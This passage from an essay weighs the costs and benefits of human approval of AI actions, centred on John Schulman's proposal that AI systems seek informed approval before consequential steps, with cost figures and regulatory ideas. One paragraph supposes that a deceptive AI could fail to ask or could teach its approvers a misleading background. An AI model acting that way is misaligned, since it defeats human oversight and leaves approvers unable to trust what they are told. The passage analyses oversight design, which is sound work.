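Unnecessary supervision can also lead to injuries and deaths. If requiring safety drivers made Waymo's rides so expensive that people drove ten million of those miles themselves, there would be about 31 more crashes with injuries, judging by the company's figures. Delaying a useful medical or scientific system could do similar harm, which is harder to see because nobody knows who would have benefited.

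### Schulman's proposal

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed keeping people in control by building AI systems that ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as a very large transaction or firing someone. He expects AI to become better than people at almost every job, which would create strong pressure to let it run companies and perhaps governments and armies.

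The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK", so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman thinks developers could start now, because approval is already useful when an AI assistant is about to spend money or give somebody's password to another website.

The quiz addresses people's tendency to stop reading what they approve, but it is expensive. In the example of the 100 agents, if each approval took half an hour instead of six minutes, the yearly cost would rise from $300,000 to $1.5 million. To justify the difference, the approvals would have to prevent 82% of the harm instead of 70%. Using the longer procedure for only the 5,000 most consequential tasks would cost $150,000, which is much easier to justify.

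The break-even formula also suggests which actions should require approval. A half-hour approval costs $30. If it reduces the chance of a serious mistake by one in 10,000, it is worth requiring when the mistake would cost more than $300,000. For a quick approval that costs $6 and is equally effective, the threshold is $60,000. These figures leave out the cost of waiting, which may be larger than the supervisor's pay if a project stops until somebody is free.

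Schulman calls the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". Approvals slow everything down, so there would be a lot of pressure to drop them. He thinks the most serious flaw is that once regulators become involved, workers in every occupation would push them to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. Those restrictions could take away many of the benefits of AI. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

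Schulman's proposal is also limited because it assumes that AI systems mostly do what their developers intend, and it relies on the AI itself to enforce the rule. An AI trying to deceive people could fail to ask, or could teach them a misleading version of the background. The proposal therefore protects better against people gradually handing over their decisions than against an AI that resists control. Limits on such an AI would have to come from outside it, for instance from a bank that refuses large payments without a person's signature.

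Regulators could reduce the risk that approval rules serve only to protect jobs by defining consequential actions by the size and reversibility of the possible harm, without naming any occupation. They could also give each rule an expiry date and require companies to record how often people reject a proposed action and whether those rejections were correct. If approvers caught most of the mistakes planted in a drill, that would be a reason to renew the rule. If they caught almost none, the rule would be protecting only jobs.
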